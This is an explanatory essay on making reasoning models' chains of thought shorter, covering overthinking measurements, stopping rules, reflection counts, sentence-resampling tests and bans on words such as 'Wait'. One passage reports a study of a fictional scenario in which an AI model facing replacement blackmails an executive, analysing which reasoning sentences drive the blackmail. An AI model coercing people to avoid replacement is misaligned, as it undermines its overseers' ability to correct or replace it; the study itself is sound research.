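# Trace analysis and internal interpretability as sources of efficiency gains in reasoning models

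## Reasoning models, their traces and their internals

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out a long chain of thought before it answers. OpenAI released an early one, o1-preview, in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek followed with R1, whose chain of thought anyone can read. The chain of thought a model writes for one problem is called its trace. Traces often run much longer than the problem needs, and researchers have published many methods for shortening them without losing accuracy. Some of these methods come from trace analysis, which studies only the written text, for example by counting words such as "Wait", labelling steps, or cutting a trace at different points. Others come from internal interpretability, which studies what happens inside the network as it writes. Many methods draw on both, which is partly why it is hard to establish whether internal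 interpretability has produced any efficiency gains that trace analysis would not have produced alone.

### How a model writes a trace, and what that costs

A language model works on tokens, pieces of text about the size of a short word. Given all the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software around the model picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again. *Entropy After ‹/Think› for reasoning model early exiting* (Wang, McInerney and colleagues, 2025) describes the format that reasoning models learn in training: the question, a marker that opens the thinking, the reasoning, a marker that closes the thinking, and the answer. In early exit, a program inserts the closing marker itself, which it can do at any point, and the model then goes on to answer. An ordinary model asked to think step by step often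 writes a few hundred tokens, while the traces of reasoning models often exceed 5,000.

A model can process the tokens of a question in parallel, but it must produce its output one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it. Every output token takes a full pass through the network. Prices reflect the difference. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra cost $10 per million input tokens, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, and $50 per million output tokens, according to *GPT-6 Astra* by the independent benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide for programmers, puts the number of reasoning tokens at a few hundred to tens of thousands per problem, and customers pay for them as output although they see at most a summary. At $50 per million, a trace of 20,000 tokens costs a dollar. At GPT-6 Astra's highest effort setting, Artificial Analysis measured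 an average of 19.2 minutes and $6.24 per task on its own collection of tests.

### Overthinking

Many of the tokens that reasoning models generate do not improve the answer. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024) made the first thorough study of this problem, which they call "overthinking", in *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?*. In their best-known example, the reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview is asked what 2 plus 3 is and responds with 901 tokens containing 13 separate solutions. The first takes 39 tokens and is correct; later ones check the sum by subtraction, in binary and in Roman numerals. Chen and colleagues measure efficiency as the share of a response's tokens used up to the first correct answer, which here is 39/901, or 4.3%. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, this share averaged 52.3% for QwQ and 51.0% for DeepSeek-R1, with responses that never reach a correct answer counted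 as zero.

This measure is rather harsh, since it treats everything after the first correct answer as waste. A model can't look up whether its answer is right, and checking that proves unnecessary on one problem may catch an error on another. Guan, Li and colleagues (2026) therefore measured how accuracy changes along the trace in *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*. They took six open models of 4 to 32 billion parameters, cut each trace into steps of about 256 tokens, forced the model to answer 16 times from every cut, and recorded the share of correct answers. For each trace, they then found the earliest cut with the highest share. On average, 64.3% of the thinking tokens came after that cut, and accuracy was 9.03 percentage points lower at the end of the trace than at the cut.

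The benchmark with the larger share of tokens after the peak had the smaller loss of accuracy. On MATH500, about 79% of the tokens came after the peak, and accuracy fell by less than two points. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, 61% came after the peak, and accuracy fell by 17 points. These accuracy losses are probably somewhat overestimated, because the peak is the best of many cuts, each scored on only 16 answers, and the best of many noisy scores tends to be higher than its true value. The finding that traces continue well past the peak is better supported. Wang and colleagues, who sampled 128 answers after every line of reasoning, saw accuracy level off within the first 10–20% of the token budget on some questions. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) reports traces far longer than the shortest prefix that yields a correct answer, both in text-only models and in models that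 reason about images.

Guan and colleagues calculate that, with perfect hindsight, a stopping rule that sets one token cap per question could match full-length accuracy with 35.0% of the full token budget. A rule that picks a separate stopping point for each trace would need only 14.2%, because two traces by the same model on the same question can waste very different numbers of tokens. A signal that follows each trace as it unfolds could therefore save a lot of tokens, and it might come from the trace's text or from the model's internals. The three published methods that Guan and colleagues tested, which lacked this hindsight, all fell well short of these limits.

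### Why efficiency is a pair of numbers

A token count means little without the accuracy achieved. Tan, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Zero-Step Thinking*, tested a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. With its normal thinking, the model scored 85.7% and used 2,455 tokens per problem. When they made it skip the thinking, it scored 72.7% and used 261. This cut token use by 89% but lowered accuracy by 13 percentage points, and whether that is a good trade depends on how much a wrong answer matters.

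A fair report of a method's results therefore gives a pair, (accuracy, tokens). One pair dominates another if it is at least as good on both numbers and better on one. Most methods have an adjustable threshold, so each produces a curve of pairs. The pairs that no other pair dominates form the Pareto frontier. Comparisons between models likewise need both score and cost. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) had GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 level on its main index, but Astra cost about 40% as much per task as Fable.

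Token counts also omit the computation needed to produce the stopping signal. This can be small, since Wang and colleagues estimate that each check by their method takes about as much computation as generating one extra token. A method that samples several trial answers at every check needs more.

### Logits, layers and activations

A toy network with a vocabulary of three tokens, "Wait", "So" and "Alternatively", can illustrate a single step. At each token position the network holds a vector of numbers, called the activation or hidden state. A layer is a stage of the calculation that takes the vectors from the stage below, mixes in information from earlier positions, and passes on the updated vectors. Suppose the last layer produces the vector (2, 1) at the current position. The network multiplies this vector by a fixed table with one row per token. If the rows are (1, 0) for "Wait", (0,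 1) for "So" and (1, −2) for "Alternatively", the results are 2, 1 and 0. These are the logits, which *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) defines as the raw scores before normalisation. The softmax function raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the total, which gives probabilities of 67% for "Wait", 24% for "So" and 9% for "Alternatively".

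These probabilities are often summarized by confidence and entropy. Confidence is the highest probability, here 67%. Entropy is the sum of −p log p over all tokens. It is 0.83 here, and would be 0 if one token had all the probability and 1.10 if all three were equally likely. Real models have dozens of layers, vectors of thousands of numbers and vocabularies of roughly a hundred thousand tokens, but the arithmetic is the same.

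The toy example also shows two ways to make "Wait" less likely. Word suppression, here subtracting 5 from the logit of "Wait", cuts the word's probability from 67% to 1%. Steering, here adding the vector (−2, 0) to the activation, cuts it from 67% to 26%. Someone who sees only the resulting text will find fewer hesitations in both cases.

### Three levels of access

Kang, Bakman and colleagues (2025), in their survey *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, sort methods for detecting false statements by how much access to the model they require. Black-box methods use only the text. Gray-box methods also use a limited signal, typically the probabilities or logits of the output tokens. White-box methods use the activations, attention weights or parameters, so they require a copy of the model on one's own machines. The same division applies to methods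 for shortening traces, and Tan and colleagues tested at least one stopping rule of each type.

Dynasor-CoT uses the model's text. At regular intervals, such as every 64 tokens, it inserts a phrase that makes the model state its current answer, and it stops the thinking once successive answers agree. DEER also elicits a trial answer, but it uses the output probabilities and stops if the model's average confidence over the answer's tokens passes a threshold. ProbeConf uses the activations. A probe (a small classifier) takes the last layer's hidden state at the end of a reasoning step and predicts whether the current answer is correct. The table gives their results for a 7-billion-parameter model on MATH500.

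| Level | Method | What ends the thinking | Accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| – | Full thinking | The model itself | 93.0% | 4,100 |
| Text | Dynasor-CoT | Trial answers agree | 89.2% | 2,993 |
| Output probabilities | DEER | High confidence in the trial answer | 93.2% | 3,912 |
| Activations | ProbeConf | Probe predicts a correct answer | 92.2% | 3,950 |

The methods can perform better than these figures suggest, because Tan and colleagues made each one decide once, before the model started thinking, which is harder than the task it was designed for.

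The literature labels the middle level inconsistently. *Diff Mining* (2026) agrees with Kang and colleagues and uses "graybox" for output logits. *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models* (2025) uses "white-box" for methods that need only token probabilities. *Data Contamination Calibration for Black-box LLMs* (2024) uses "black-box" for models whose interface returns the probabilities of the top few tokens. Tan and colleagues themselves classify DEER under "internal states", next to the probe.

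Token probabilities can be grouped with either the text or the activations. Some companies let customers see a few token probabilities, but none let them see activations through the same interface, which is a reason to group the probabilities with the text. The reason to group them with the activations is that they are computed from the logits, which are the last activation multiplied by a fixed matrix. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) supports this second grouping with results from a different field. A simple regression recovered much of the information about a text's probability from hidden states, and the probabilities added little to a probe that already had those states. However, confidence and entropy each reduce thousands of numbers to one, and earlier layers may hold information that this one number lacks.

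Methods that use the same signal can also need different levels of access to the model, as entropy shows. Wang and colleagues append the closing marker to the unfinished trace, compute the entropy of the next token, and stop when that value stabilizes. This method needs the output probabilities, which are the middle level of access, and it saved 12–22% of tokens on two mathematics benchmarks without loss of accuracy. They also had a small local model read the trace of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and compute the entropy instead, so that the method needed only the text of the trace from Claude. *RKSC* (2026) computes an entropy from the activations after every layer, which requires full access to the network. It seems best to treat output probabilities as a separate level and to classify each method by what it reads.

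Reading a model's output and changing it require separate permissions. *Sketch-Guided Constrained Decoding for Boosting Blackbox Large Language Models without Logit Access* (2024) distinguishes read access to the token probabilities from write access, which allows a user to raise or lower chosen logits. Suppressing words requires write access but no access to the network's internals. When a model's traces are hidden, as with OpenAI's, outsiders can't read even the text, while the developer has all three levels of access.

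### Which level did the work?

The word "interpretability" covers all of this. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a survey, groups studies that redraw written traces as trees and graphs with studies of probes and steering, and calls them all "mechanistic". When a paper on "reasoning interpretability" reports a shorter trace, the reader therefore has to check whether the reduction came from working with the text, the output probabilities, or the activations and weights.

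A method's savings often have more than one source. DEER reads probabilities, but it chooses where to read them by searching the text for words such as "Wait", so some of its saving may come from the word list. Wenshuo Wang (2026) argues more broadly in *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* that many experiments change the visible text, the hidden states and the amount of computation together, and so cannot show which of them mattered. Wang thinks reasoning takes place mainly in the hidden states. Even if that is right, a method may not need to look there to save tokens, because the same information may be readable in the trace.

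The marginal saving of an internal method is the number of tokens it saves beyond the best text-only method at equal accuracy. The counterfactual contribution of a line of research is the part of a gain that would have come later, or not at all, without that research. Suppose full traces average 10,000 tokens, the best text-only method reduces them to 7,000, and a steering method reduces them to 6,000, all at 90% accuracy. Suppose also that, without interpretability research, developers reading traces would have found a better text rule a year later that reached 6,400. The marginal saving of steering is then 1,000 tokens, and the counterfactual contribution of interpretability research is 1,000 tokens during the first year and 400 after that.

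- Marginal saving: 7,000 − 6,000 = 1,000 tokens per problem.
- Counterfactual contribution: 1,000 tokens per problem for one year, then 6,400 − 6,000 = 400.

A paper that compares its method only with full thinking would report 4,000.

Marginal savings have to be compared at equal accuracy. In the table above, Dynasor-CoT uses far fewer tokens than ProbeConf but scores three points lower, so those two rows don't show a marginal saving for either method. To measure one, we would have to run both methods on the same model and adjust the thresholds until the accuracies matched. Estimating the counterfactual contribution requires a judgement about who was already reading traces and what they would have tried next. This contribution can exceed the marginal saving. If a study of activations gives someone the idea for a text rule that works as well as the internal method, the internal method's marginal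 saving drops to zero, even though perhaps nobody would have tried the rule without the study.

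## Counting hesitation words and reflection loops

Trace analysis usually starts by splitting each trace into steps, labeling the steps, and counting how often each label appears in traces that end in right and wrong answers. This takes only the text and a short script. Wrong answers tend to come with more reflection, which has made reflection look wasteful, but the counts can't show that it is, because hard problems cause both reflection and errors. Tests that remove a sentence and measure how the final answer changes give better evidence, and they don't need activations either.

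### From a trace to a count

Reasoning models tend to leave a blank line between steps, so a program can split the trace there. *SEAL* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) then sorts the steps into three types by keyword. A transition step starts with "Alternatively" or contains a phrase such as "another way" or "another method". A reflection step starts with "Wait" or contains a phrase such as "verify", "make sure" or "let me check". All other steps are execution steps, in which the model carries on with the solution.

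The table applies these rules to an invented trace. The problem is to count the whole numbers from 1 to 50 that are divisible by 3 or 5, and the correct answer is 23. The example uses words in place of tokens.

| Step | Text | Label | Words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | I need the numbers from 1 to 50 that 3 or 5 divides. | Execution | 13 |
| 2 | There are 16 multiples of 3 and 10 multiples of 5, so 26. | Execution | 13 |
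| 3 | Wait, 15, 30 and 45 are in both lists. | Reflection | 9 |
| 4 | Taking those 3 away leaves 23. | Execution | 6 |
| 5 | Alternatively, count the numbers that neither 3 nor 5 divides. | Transition | 10 |
| 6 | There are 27 of those, and 50 minus 27 is 23. | Execution | 11 |
| 7 | Let me check: 16 plus 10 minus 3 is 23. | Reflection | 10 |
| 8 | So the answer is 23. | Execution | 5 |

Two of the eight steps are reflection steps, and they contain 19 of the 77 words, so the reflection rate is about 25% whether measured by steps or by words.

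That figure depends heavily on the counting rules. *ReflCtrl* (Yan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) counts every match of four keywords ("wait", "let me check", "double-check" and "alternatively") as reflection, which raises the rate here to 38%. *ConCISE* (Qiao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) also uses a judging model, Qwen-Max, which reads the whole trace and marks every step of a reflection, including those that follow the opening "Wait". Such a judge would probably group step 3 with the subtraction it leads to, and step 5 with the calculation after it. Reflection would then take up five of the eight steps and 60% of the words. Reflection rates from different papers are therefore not directly comparable.

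Keyword rules miss many reflections that a judging model finds, but they work on traces of any length. Qwen-Max became less reliable on traces above 5,000 tokens, so Qiao and colleagues counted steps for only 340 MATH500 problems with shorter traces. This excludes the longest traces, which may well be the most wasteful.

*Do LLMs Really Need 10+ Thoughts* (2025) describes a procedure that tracks answers instead of words. It cuts a trace into passages that each contain an answer, then draws a graph with one node for each distinct answer. The invented trace would produce two nodes, 26 and 23, with one move from 26 to 23 and two returns to 23. A long run of returns to the same answer is a reflection loop, and the graph shows it even if the model's checks use words that no keyword list covers.

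### What the counts show

In the SEAL study, Chen and colleagues counted the execution, reflection and transition steps in MATH500 traces from a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The average length of correct responses rose with difficulty, from 1,534 to 3,323 tokens. At the same difficulty level, wrong answers contained more steps of all three types than correct ones. Chen and colleagues attribute most of the increase to reflection and transition steps, because several execution steps usually follow each one. They also show a trace in which a 7-billion-parameter model reaches the correct answer, 12, several times but keeps checking and switching approach, and finally gives a wrong answer.

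Yan and colleagues found that reflection steps took 23.2% of an 8-billion-parameter distilled model's reasoning tokens on GSM8K and 35.9% on the harder MATH500. When they sampled ten answers per question, accuracy fell as the share of reflection steps rose.

Fewer hesitation words can also accompany more wrong answers. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) gave a 14-billion-parameter distilled model multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint, such as a remark that a professor favours a certain wrong answer. They selected 40 questions on which the hint made that answer at least 10 percentage points more likely. On these questions, "wait" appeared 30% less often in traces with the hint than in those without it. The model may have had less reason to doubt an answer that the hint supported.

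### Difficulty as a confound

Suppose reflection doesn't affect whether an answer is right, but a model reflects more on hard questions. The table gives invented figures for 200 traces.

| Questions | Little reflection | Much reflection |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 80 traces, 90% correct | 20 traces, 90% correct |
| Hard | 20 traces, 30% correct | 80 traces, 30% correct |
| All | 100 traces, 78% correct | 100 traces, 42% correct |

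Within each row of questions, accuracy is the same with little reflection as with much. Pooling the rows produces a 36-point gap in accuracy, which comes entirely from the mix of easy and hard questions. Someone who saw only the pooled figures might wrongly conclude that cutting reflection would raise accuracy.

Yan and colleagues found signs of this in their own data. They classed GSM8K questions as easy if the model got them right more than 80% of the time, hard if less than 50%, and medium otherwise. The average reflection rate was 25.8% on easy questions and 37.5% on hard ones. Within each class, they found no correlation between reflection rate and correctness.

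They take this as a hint that reflection may be redundant even on hard questions. I would not put much weight on it.

The difficulty classes are defined by accuracy, so accuracy can vary only a little within each class, which makes any correlation hard to detect. The null result would also appear if some reflections corrected answers and others spoiled them. It does undermine the argument from the pooled counts, because the link between reflection and error largely disappears once difficulty is held roughly constant.

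The SEAL comparison has a related weakness. MATH problems have difficulty levels from 1 to 5, and each level covers a wide range. The level 3 problems that a small model fails are probably harder for it than the ones it solves, so the extra steps in wrong answers may still reflect difficulty. Failure can also make a response longer, because a model that can't find an answer keeps generating steps.

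### Removing a sentence and resampling

To separate cause from correlation, a researcher has to change the trace and keep the question fixed. Deleting a sentence from a finished trace is not enough, because the model wrote everything after it with that sentence in view. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, therefore make the model write the rest of the trace again. For each sentence, their procedure has four steps:

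1. Cut the trace just before the sentence and let the model continue to a final answer 100 times. Each continuation opens with a replacement sentence.
2. Cut the trace just after the sentence and let the model continue another 100 times.
3. From the first set, keep only the continuations whose replacement differs in meaning from the original. A small separate model makes this comparison by turning sentences into vectors.
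4. Compare the final answers in the two sets.

The comparison uses the KL divergence, the sum over all answers of p log(p/q), where p is an answer's share without the sentence and q is its share with it. The result is zero if the sentence doesn't change the shares. In the invented trace, suppose 95% of continuations reach 23 and 5% reach 26 when the model has written "Wait, 15, 30 and 45 are in both lists", but 60% reach 23 and 40% reach 26 when it has written something else. The importance of that sentence is 0.6 log(0.6/0.95) + 0.4 log(0.4/0.05), or about 0.56. For the late check in step 7, the split might be 99% to 1% with the sentence and 98% to 2% without it, which gives about 0.004. A keyword count gives both sentences the same label and weight.

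Bogdan and colleagues applied the method to a 14-billion-parameter distilled model on ten competition problems that it solves between 25% and 75% of the time. They took one correct and one incorrect trace for each problem, averaging 144 sentences per trace, and had GPT-4o sort the sentences into eight categories. Sentences that set out a plan, express doubt or backtrack had more influence on the final answer than calculations or recalled facts. Sentences that check earlier work had less influence. An 8-billion-parameter model showed a similar pattern on the same problems.

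Keyword lists tend to count both doubting and checking as "reflection", but the two kinds of sentence differ in how much they change the answer. A method that removes both may therefore lose some useful corrections along with checks that have little effect. However, the sample is small, and the results depend on the choice of problems. On a question that the model always gets right, nearly every sentence would have an importance close to zero.

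One of the ten problems is to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first gets 20, by counting four binary digits for each of the five base-16 digits. The share of continuations that end correctly falls steadily from sentence 6 to sentence 12. It jumps at sentence 13, where the model decides to convert the number to decimal first, because this method leads to the correct answer, 19. Forcing the model to answer at sentence 13 does not reveal this jump, since the model has chosen the method but has not yet carried it out. Resampling measures what a sentence contributes to the reasoning that follows, but forced answers are still the right test for early exit, which depends on whether the model could answer at that point.

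The same data can show how a reflection loop starts. Bogdan and colleagues also measured how much each sentence changes the probability that a given later sentence appears. In another problem, the model must find how many more 4s than 8s are needed to number the pages of a 488-page book. In an incorrect trace, it calculates a difference of 89 and then writes "Wait, that seems quite a large difference." This sentence raises the probability of five later doubts and checks by 25 to 32 percentage points each. A count would record six hesitations, although the first makes the other five more likely. The doubt was justified, because the model had counted 48 fours in the units place instead of 49, and the correct difference is 90. But one of the later checks went back to the hundreds place, where the count was already correct.

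### Sentences that come back

A model may restate a removed sentence a few lines later. The final answer then hardly changes, so the sentence looks unimportant even if its content is essential. To account for this, Macar and colleagues count how many times they have to resample before the content stops reappearing, which they call resilience. They also recalculate importance using only continuations in which nothing similar appears anywhere later in the trace.

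They tried this on a fictional scenario in which an AI system, facing replacement, can blackmail an executive. With the original measure, all categories of sentence had roughly equal importance across four reasoning models. With the stricter one, sentences that form a plan stood out as important, while sentences about self-preservation had almost no influence and disappeared after one to four attempts to remove them. These rankings can't be assumed to hold for mathematics, but the problem with the simpler measure is general. If a model replaces a deleted "Wait" with another doubt two sentences later, a single deletion can't show whether the doubt was needed.

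The same study shows that a sentence can correlate strongly with a decision but have little influence on it. When a model screened job applicants, the sentence "Therefore, the answer is no" preceded a refusal 99% of the time, but its causal effect was tiny because the earlier reasoning had already determined the decision.

Macar and colleagues also compared sentences the model produced when resampled with sentences that people wrote and inserted. In the blackmail scenario, handwritten doubts and objections changed the outcome very little, while resampled ones eliminated blackmail in some cases. On mathematics problems, by contrast, the model continued as if nothing had been inserted after 9% of handwritten insertions and 32% of resampled ones. Results from edited traces thus depend on both the kind of edit and the task.

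### The cost of resampling, and a cheaper substitute

At 100 continuations per sentence, a trace of 144 sentences requires up to 14,400 continuations. If each runs to half the average trace length of 4,208 tokens, the total is about 30 million tokens. *Does the Model Know Which Steps Matter?* likewise describes resampling as requiring too much compute to deploy at scale. Researchers can use it to decide which kinds of sentence to target, but running it alongside a model wouldn't save tokens.

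*Giving Credit Where It's Due* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a method that needs less compute. A judging model reads the trace once and marks which earlier steps each step relies on. A step with no path to the final answer is a dead end. This method catches waste that keyword counts miss, such as a confidently worded calculation whose result the model never uses. In a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, between 19.5% and 25.3% of steps were dead ends, depending on which of three judging models marked the links. Because the judge infers these links from the text, they are weaker evidence of influence than resampling.

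Zhou and colleagues then used the links in training, giving more credit to steps that later reasoning relies on and to steps that raise the model's probability of the correct answer. On MATH500, the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 rose from 84.7% to 87.4%, while its response length fell from 2,488 tokens to 1,513. Ordinary reinforcement learning produced shorter responses, at 1,347 tokens, but only 82.3% accuracy.

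They tested what each signal contributed on the mathematics model, averaging over four benchmarks.

| Training signal | Accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Links and output probabilities | 81.9% | 352 |
| Links only | 81.3% | 370 |
| Output probabilities only | 78.3% | 459 |
| Links shuffled between steps, with output probabilities | 79.1% | 340 |

Most of the benefit came from the links, which a judge can identify from the text alone. The shuffled version was just as short, so the information about which steps matter seems to have helped preserve accuracy more than reduce length.

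## Shortening reasoning by suppressing words

Reflection steps tend to start with one of a few words, so preventing the model from writing those words is an easy way to shorten a trace. Word suppression needs no training, only the ability to modify the logits. In published tests, it has reduced token use by about 5% to 60%. Accuracy often holds, though it drops sharply for some models on hard problems. Banning a word also doesn't reliably remove the reflection, because a model can express the same doubt in other words.

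### How a penalty changes the next word

Suppose a model has just finished a step, and the only candidates for the next word are "Wait", "So" and "Then", with logits of 2.0, 1.5 and 1.0. The softmax function gives "Wait" a probability of about 0.51. A penalty of 3 on "Wait" lowers its logit to −1.0 and its probability to about 0.05.

| Next word | Logit | Probability | Logit with penalty | Probability with penalty |
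|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 2.0 | 0.51 | −1.0 | 0.05 |
| So | 1.5 | 0.31 | 1.5 | 0.59 |
| Then | 1.0 | 0.19 | 1.0 | 0.36 |

Suppressing "Wait" redistributes its probability among the other options, such as "So" and "Then", in proportion to how likely they already were. If the next most likely option was "So", the model continues with the solution, but if it was "Let me double-check", the model still reflects.

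A penalty of λ multiplies a word's odds by e^−λ, which is about 1/20 for a penalty of 3. The penalty has less effect when the model is nearly certain of the next word. For example, it lowers the probability of "Wait" only from 0.99 to 0.83. A ban sets the logit to a huge negative number, which removes the word however likely it was. Methods differ mainly in which words they target, how strongly they suppress them, and where in the trace they do so.

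### NoWait

*Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency* (2025) presents NoWait, a method that bans a list of words for the whole trace. To draw up the list, Wang, Feng and colleagues ran the reasoning model QwQ-32B 32 times on AIME 2025, a set of 30 competition problems, split the traces at blank lines and picked out the most frequent words. They report 15 words, but the printed list has 17. Some express hesitation ("wait", "hmm", "maybe", "oh", "ah"), some signal a check ("verify", "check", "double-check") and some mark a change of direction ("but", "however", "alternatively"). The list also includes everyday words such as "now", "any", "other" and "again".

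A vocabulary usually has several tokens for one word, with and without a capital or a leading space, so Wang and colleagues searched each model's whole vocabulary for tokens containing a keyword. The search also matched unrelated words, such as "Ohio" for "oh", which they removed by hand. This manual step matters a lot because "any" is also part of "many" and "now" is part of "know". During generation, the software gives every token left on the list a large negative logit.

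They tested the ban on text, image and video problems, with five runs per benchmark and a limit of 32,768 tokens. Responses that reached the limit before finishing counted as wrong. The table shows some of the results.

| Model | Benchmark | Accuracy | Tokens | Saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | AMC 2023 | 91.3% → 95.5% | 7,542 → 5,267 | 30% |
| QwQ-32B | AIME 2024 | 73.3% → 71.3% | 14,142 → 11,907 | 16% |
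| QwQ-32B | AIME 2025 | 66.7% → 68.0% | 15,240 → 10,548 | 31% |
| Phi4-Reasoning-Plus | AIME 2025 | 59.3% → 62.7% | 16,257 → 12,490 | 23% |
| Qwen3-32B | AIME 2025 | 66.7% → 64.4% | 14,987 → 12,930 | 14% |
| Qwen3-32B | GPQA-Diamond | 69.2% → 63.1% | 5,613 → 4,788 | 15% |
| Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking | MMMU-Pro (images) | 61.3% → 58.7% | 2,975 → 1,457 | 51% |
| Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking | EMMA-mini (images) | 34.8% → 27.5% | 5,734 → 2,269 | 60% |
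| QvQ-72B-Preview | MMVU (video) | 64.1% → 62.2% | 1,734 → 1,260 | 27% |

QwQ's gain of 1.3 points on AIME 2025 is only two more correct answers out of 150, so it is best treated as no change. The reduction of nearly a third in tokens is much too large to be chance. The keywords also came from AIME 2025, which could make the method look better on that benchmark. This bias is probably small, because QwQ saved almost as many tokens proportionally on AMC 2023, and the other two text models also saved tokens using keywords from QwQ's traces.

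Wang and colleagues conclude that the ban does not compromise the models' usefulness. This is fair for the three large text models on mathematics but too generous for the other results. Accuracy fell in all eight tests on images, and Kimi-VL lost 7.25 points on EMMA-mini, about a fifth of its correct answers. The largest savings also come from the image model, while the three text models saved between 13% and 31% on mathematics.

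### Do distilled models need the words?

Much larger losses appeared in smaller models that learned to reason by imitating the traces of larger ones. On the fairly easy AMC 2023, the ban lowered the scores of the Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters by at most three points. On AIME 2025, the 14-billion-parameter model fell from 78.0% to 61.3%, the 8-billion from 74.6% to 60.0%, and the 4-billion from 70.0% to 56.7%. A 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 fell from 40.0% to 31.3%. Wang and colleagues conclude that distilled models cannot reason without "Wait", whereas models trained by reinforcement learning can. In their view, imitation teaches a model a fixed reasoning structure, and removing the keywords breaks it.

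The drops are large enough to take seriously, but the explanation is doubtful because the three distilled Qwen3 models are also the three smallest, so size could explain the difference equally well. All three also score higher than the 32-billion-parameter model on AIME 2025 before the ban, which suggests that their baselines may be too high. The 4-billion-parameter model's reported 23-point gain on GPQA-Diamond from the ban, which put it above the largest model, is hard to believe.

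The distinction between the two groups is also unclear. *Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) traces the word "wait" through the training histories of open models and lists QwQ-32B among those fine-tuned on reasoning traces, yet that model did well under the ban.

Other studies have suppressed fewer words in distilled models, or suppressed them less strictly, with much smaller losses. Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?*, banned eight words and phrases, including "wait", "but", "maybe" and "okay", in a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Across six mathematics benchmarks, average length fell by 30.6%, from 6,105 tokens to 4,234, and accuracy rose by 0.1 points.

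However, they stopped every response at 8,192 tokens. The unmodified model averaged 7,410 tokens on AIME 2024, so many of its responses must have hit the limit. Under such a limit, shorter traces gain accuracy simply because more of them finish, which can hide losses elsewhere.

Ding and colleagues also investigated why "wait" repeats. In the 100 responses with the most "wait" tokens, the model gave the word an average probability of 0.88 where it appeared. A penalty of 3 would lower that to 0.27, so a mild penalty may do little in these responses. When they inserted a single "wait" into 100 responses that had none, the probability of another rose about 100-fold over the next 20 positions. Blocking one "wait" may therefore prevent several more. Bogdan and colleagues found a similar pattern in the page-numbering problem, where one doubt led to a series of later checks.

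Ding and colleagues then trained the same model on a mixture of ordinary responses and responses generated with the words banned. The trained model scored 3.9 points higher than the ban alone but saved only 15.4% of tokens.

Results for "NoWait" in other papers may come from a different keyword list. For instance, *ThinkBrake* (2025) uses only eight keywords in its NoWait baseline, according to its appendix.

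### Suppressing only the less likely "Wait"

A full ban on "wait" removes both useful and useless reflection. *Oops, Wait* (2026) divides uses of the word by whether they come before or after the probability of the answer jumps. Those before the jump, called "rethink" waits, extend or reconsider the reasoning. Those after it, called "recall" waits, usually occur when the model is re-checking or restating a solution it already has. Ideally, a method would suppress only the recall waits.

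Liu, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models*, target a similar group of reflections, those that merely confirm what came before. They had a 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model solve 500 problems and used a larger model to label the reflections. On a hand-labelled sample, the larger model's labels were correct 80.6% of the time. The first word of a self-affirming reflection tended to have a lower probability than the first word of other reflections. Their rule therefore bans "wait" only where its probability is below a threshold, so it needs access to the output probabilities.

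With the threshold that worked best for each model, the rule saved 18.7% of tokens in a distilled model with 1.5 billion parameters, 14.3% in one with 7 billion, 11.1% in one with 32 billion, 9.1% in QwQ-32B and 8.4% in Qwen3-32B. Each model's average accuracy over four mathematics benchmarks changed by less than a point. But these thresholds were 0.7 or 0.9, high enough that the rule blocks most uses of the word. In their analysis, Liu and colleagues identified 0.3 as the value that separates self-affirming reflections from the others, and at that threshold the rule saved only 0.6% to 6.5% of tokens.

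They also applied a constant penalty to the same word in the smallest model, a variant of an earlier method that discourages switching between approaches for a limited number of tokens. The table compares the two by their averages over the four benchmarks.

| Rule for "wait" | Reads probabilities | Accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| No suppression | No | 64.9% | 8,238 |
| Ban if probability is below 0.3 | Yes | 65.2% | 7,702 |
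| Ban if probability is below 0.9 | Yes | 64.2% | 6,694 |
| Penalty of 3 throughout | No | 63.9% | 6,459 |
| Penalty of 10 throughout | No | 64.7% | 6,567 |

The constant penalty of 10 was slightly better on both numbers than the 0.9 threshold. The differences are small and come from one model, but they don't suggest that reading the probabilities saved anything extra. Adding more words to the list had a larger effect. With "alternatively" and "but" included and a threshold of 0.5, the same model used 31% fewer tokens at an average accuracy of 64.6%. Its accuracy on AIME 2024, the hardest of the four benchmarks, fell from 31.7% to 26.7%.

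### Suppressing words once the answer has settled

Another way to preserve useful reflection is to wait until the model seems to have an answer. *CALM* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes the model give a trial answer after every step, on a side branch that does not affect the trace. Once a set number of consecutive answers agree, CALM suppresses "Wait", "Alternatively" and "Hmm" for the rest of the trace. The hard version bans these words, while the soft version penalises them by 10(1 − ρ^c), where c is the number written since the answers agreed and ρ is a constant between 0 and 1. The penalty is zero for the first such word and then grows towards 10.

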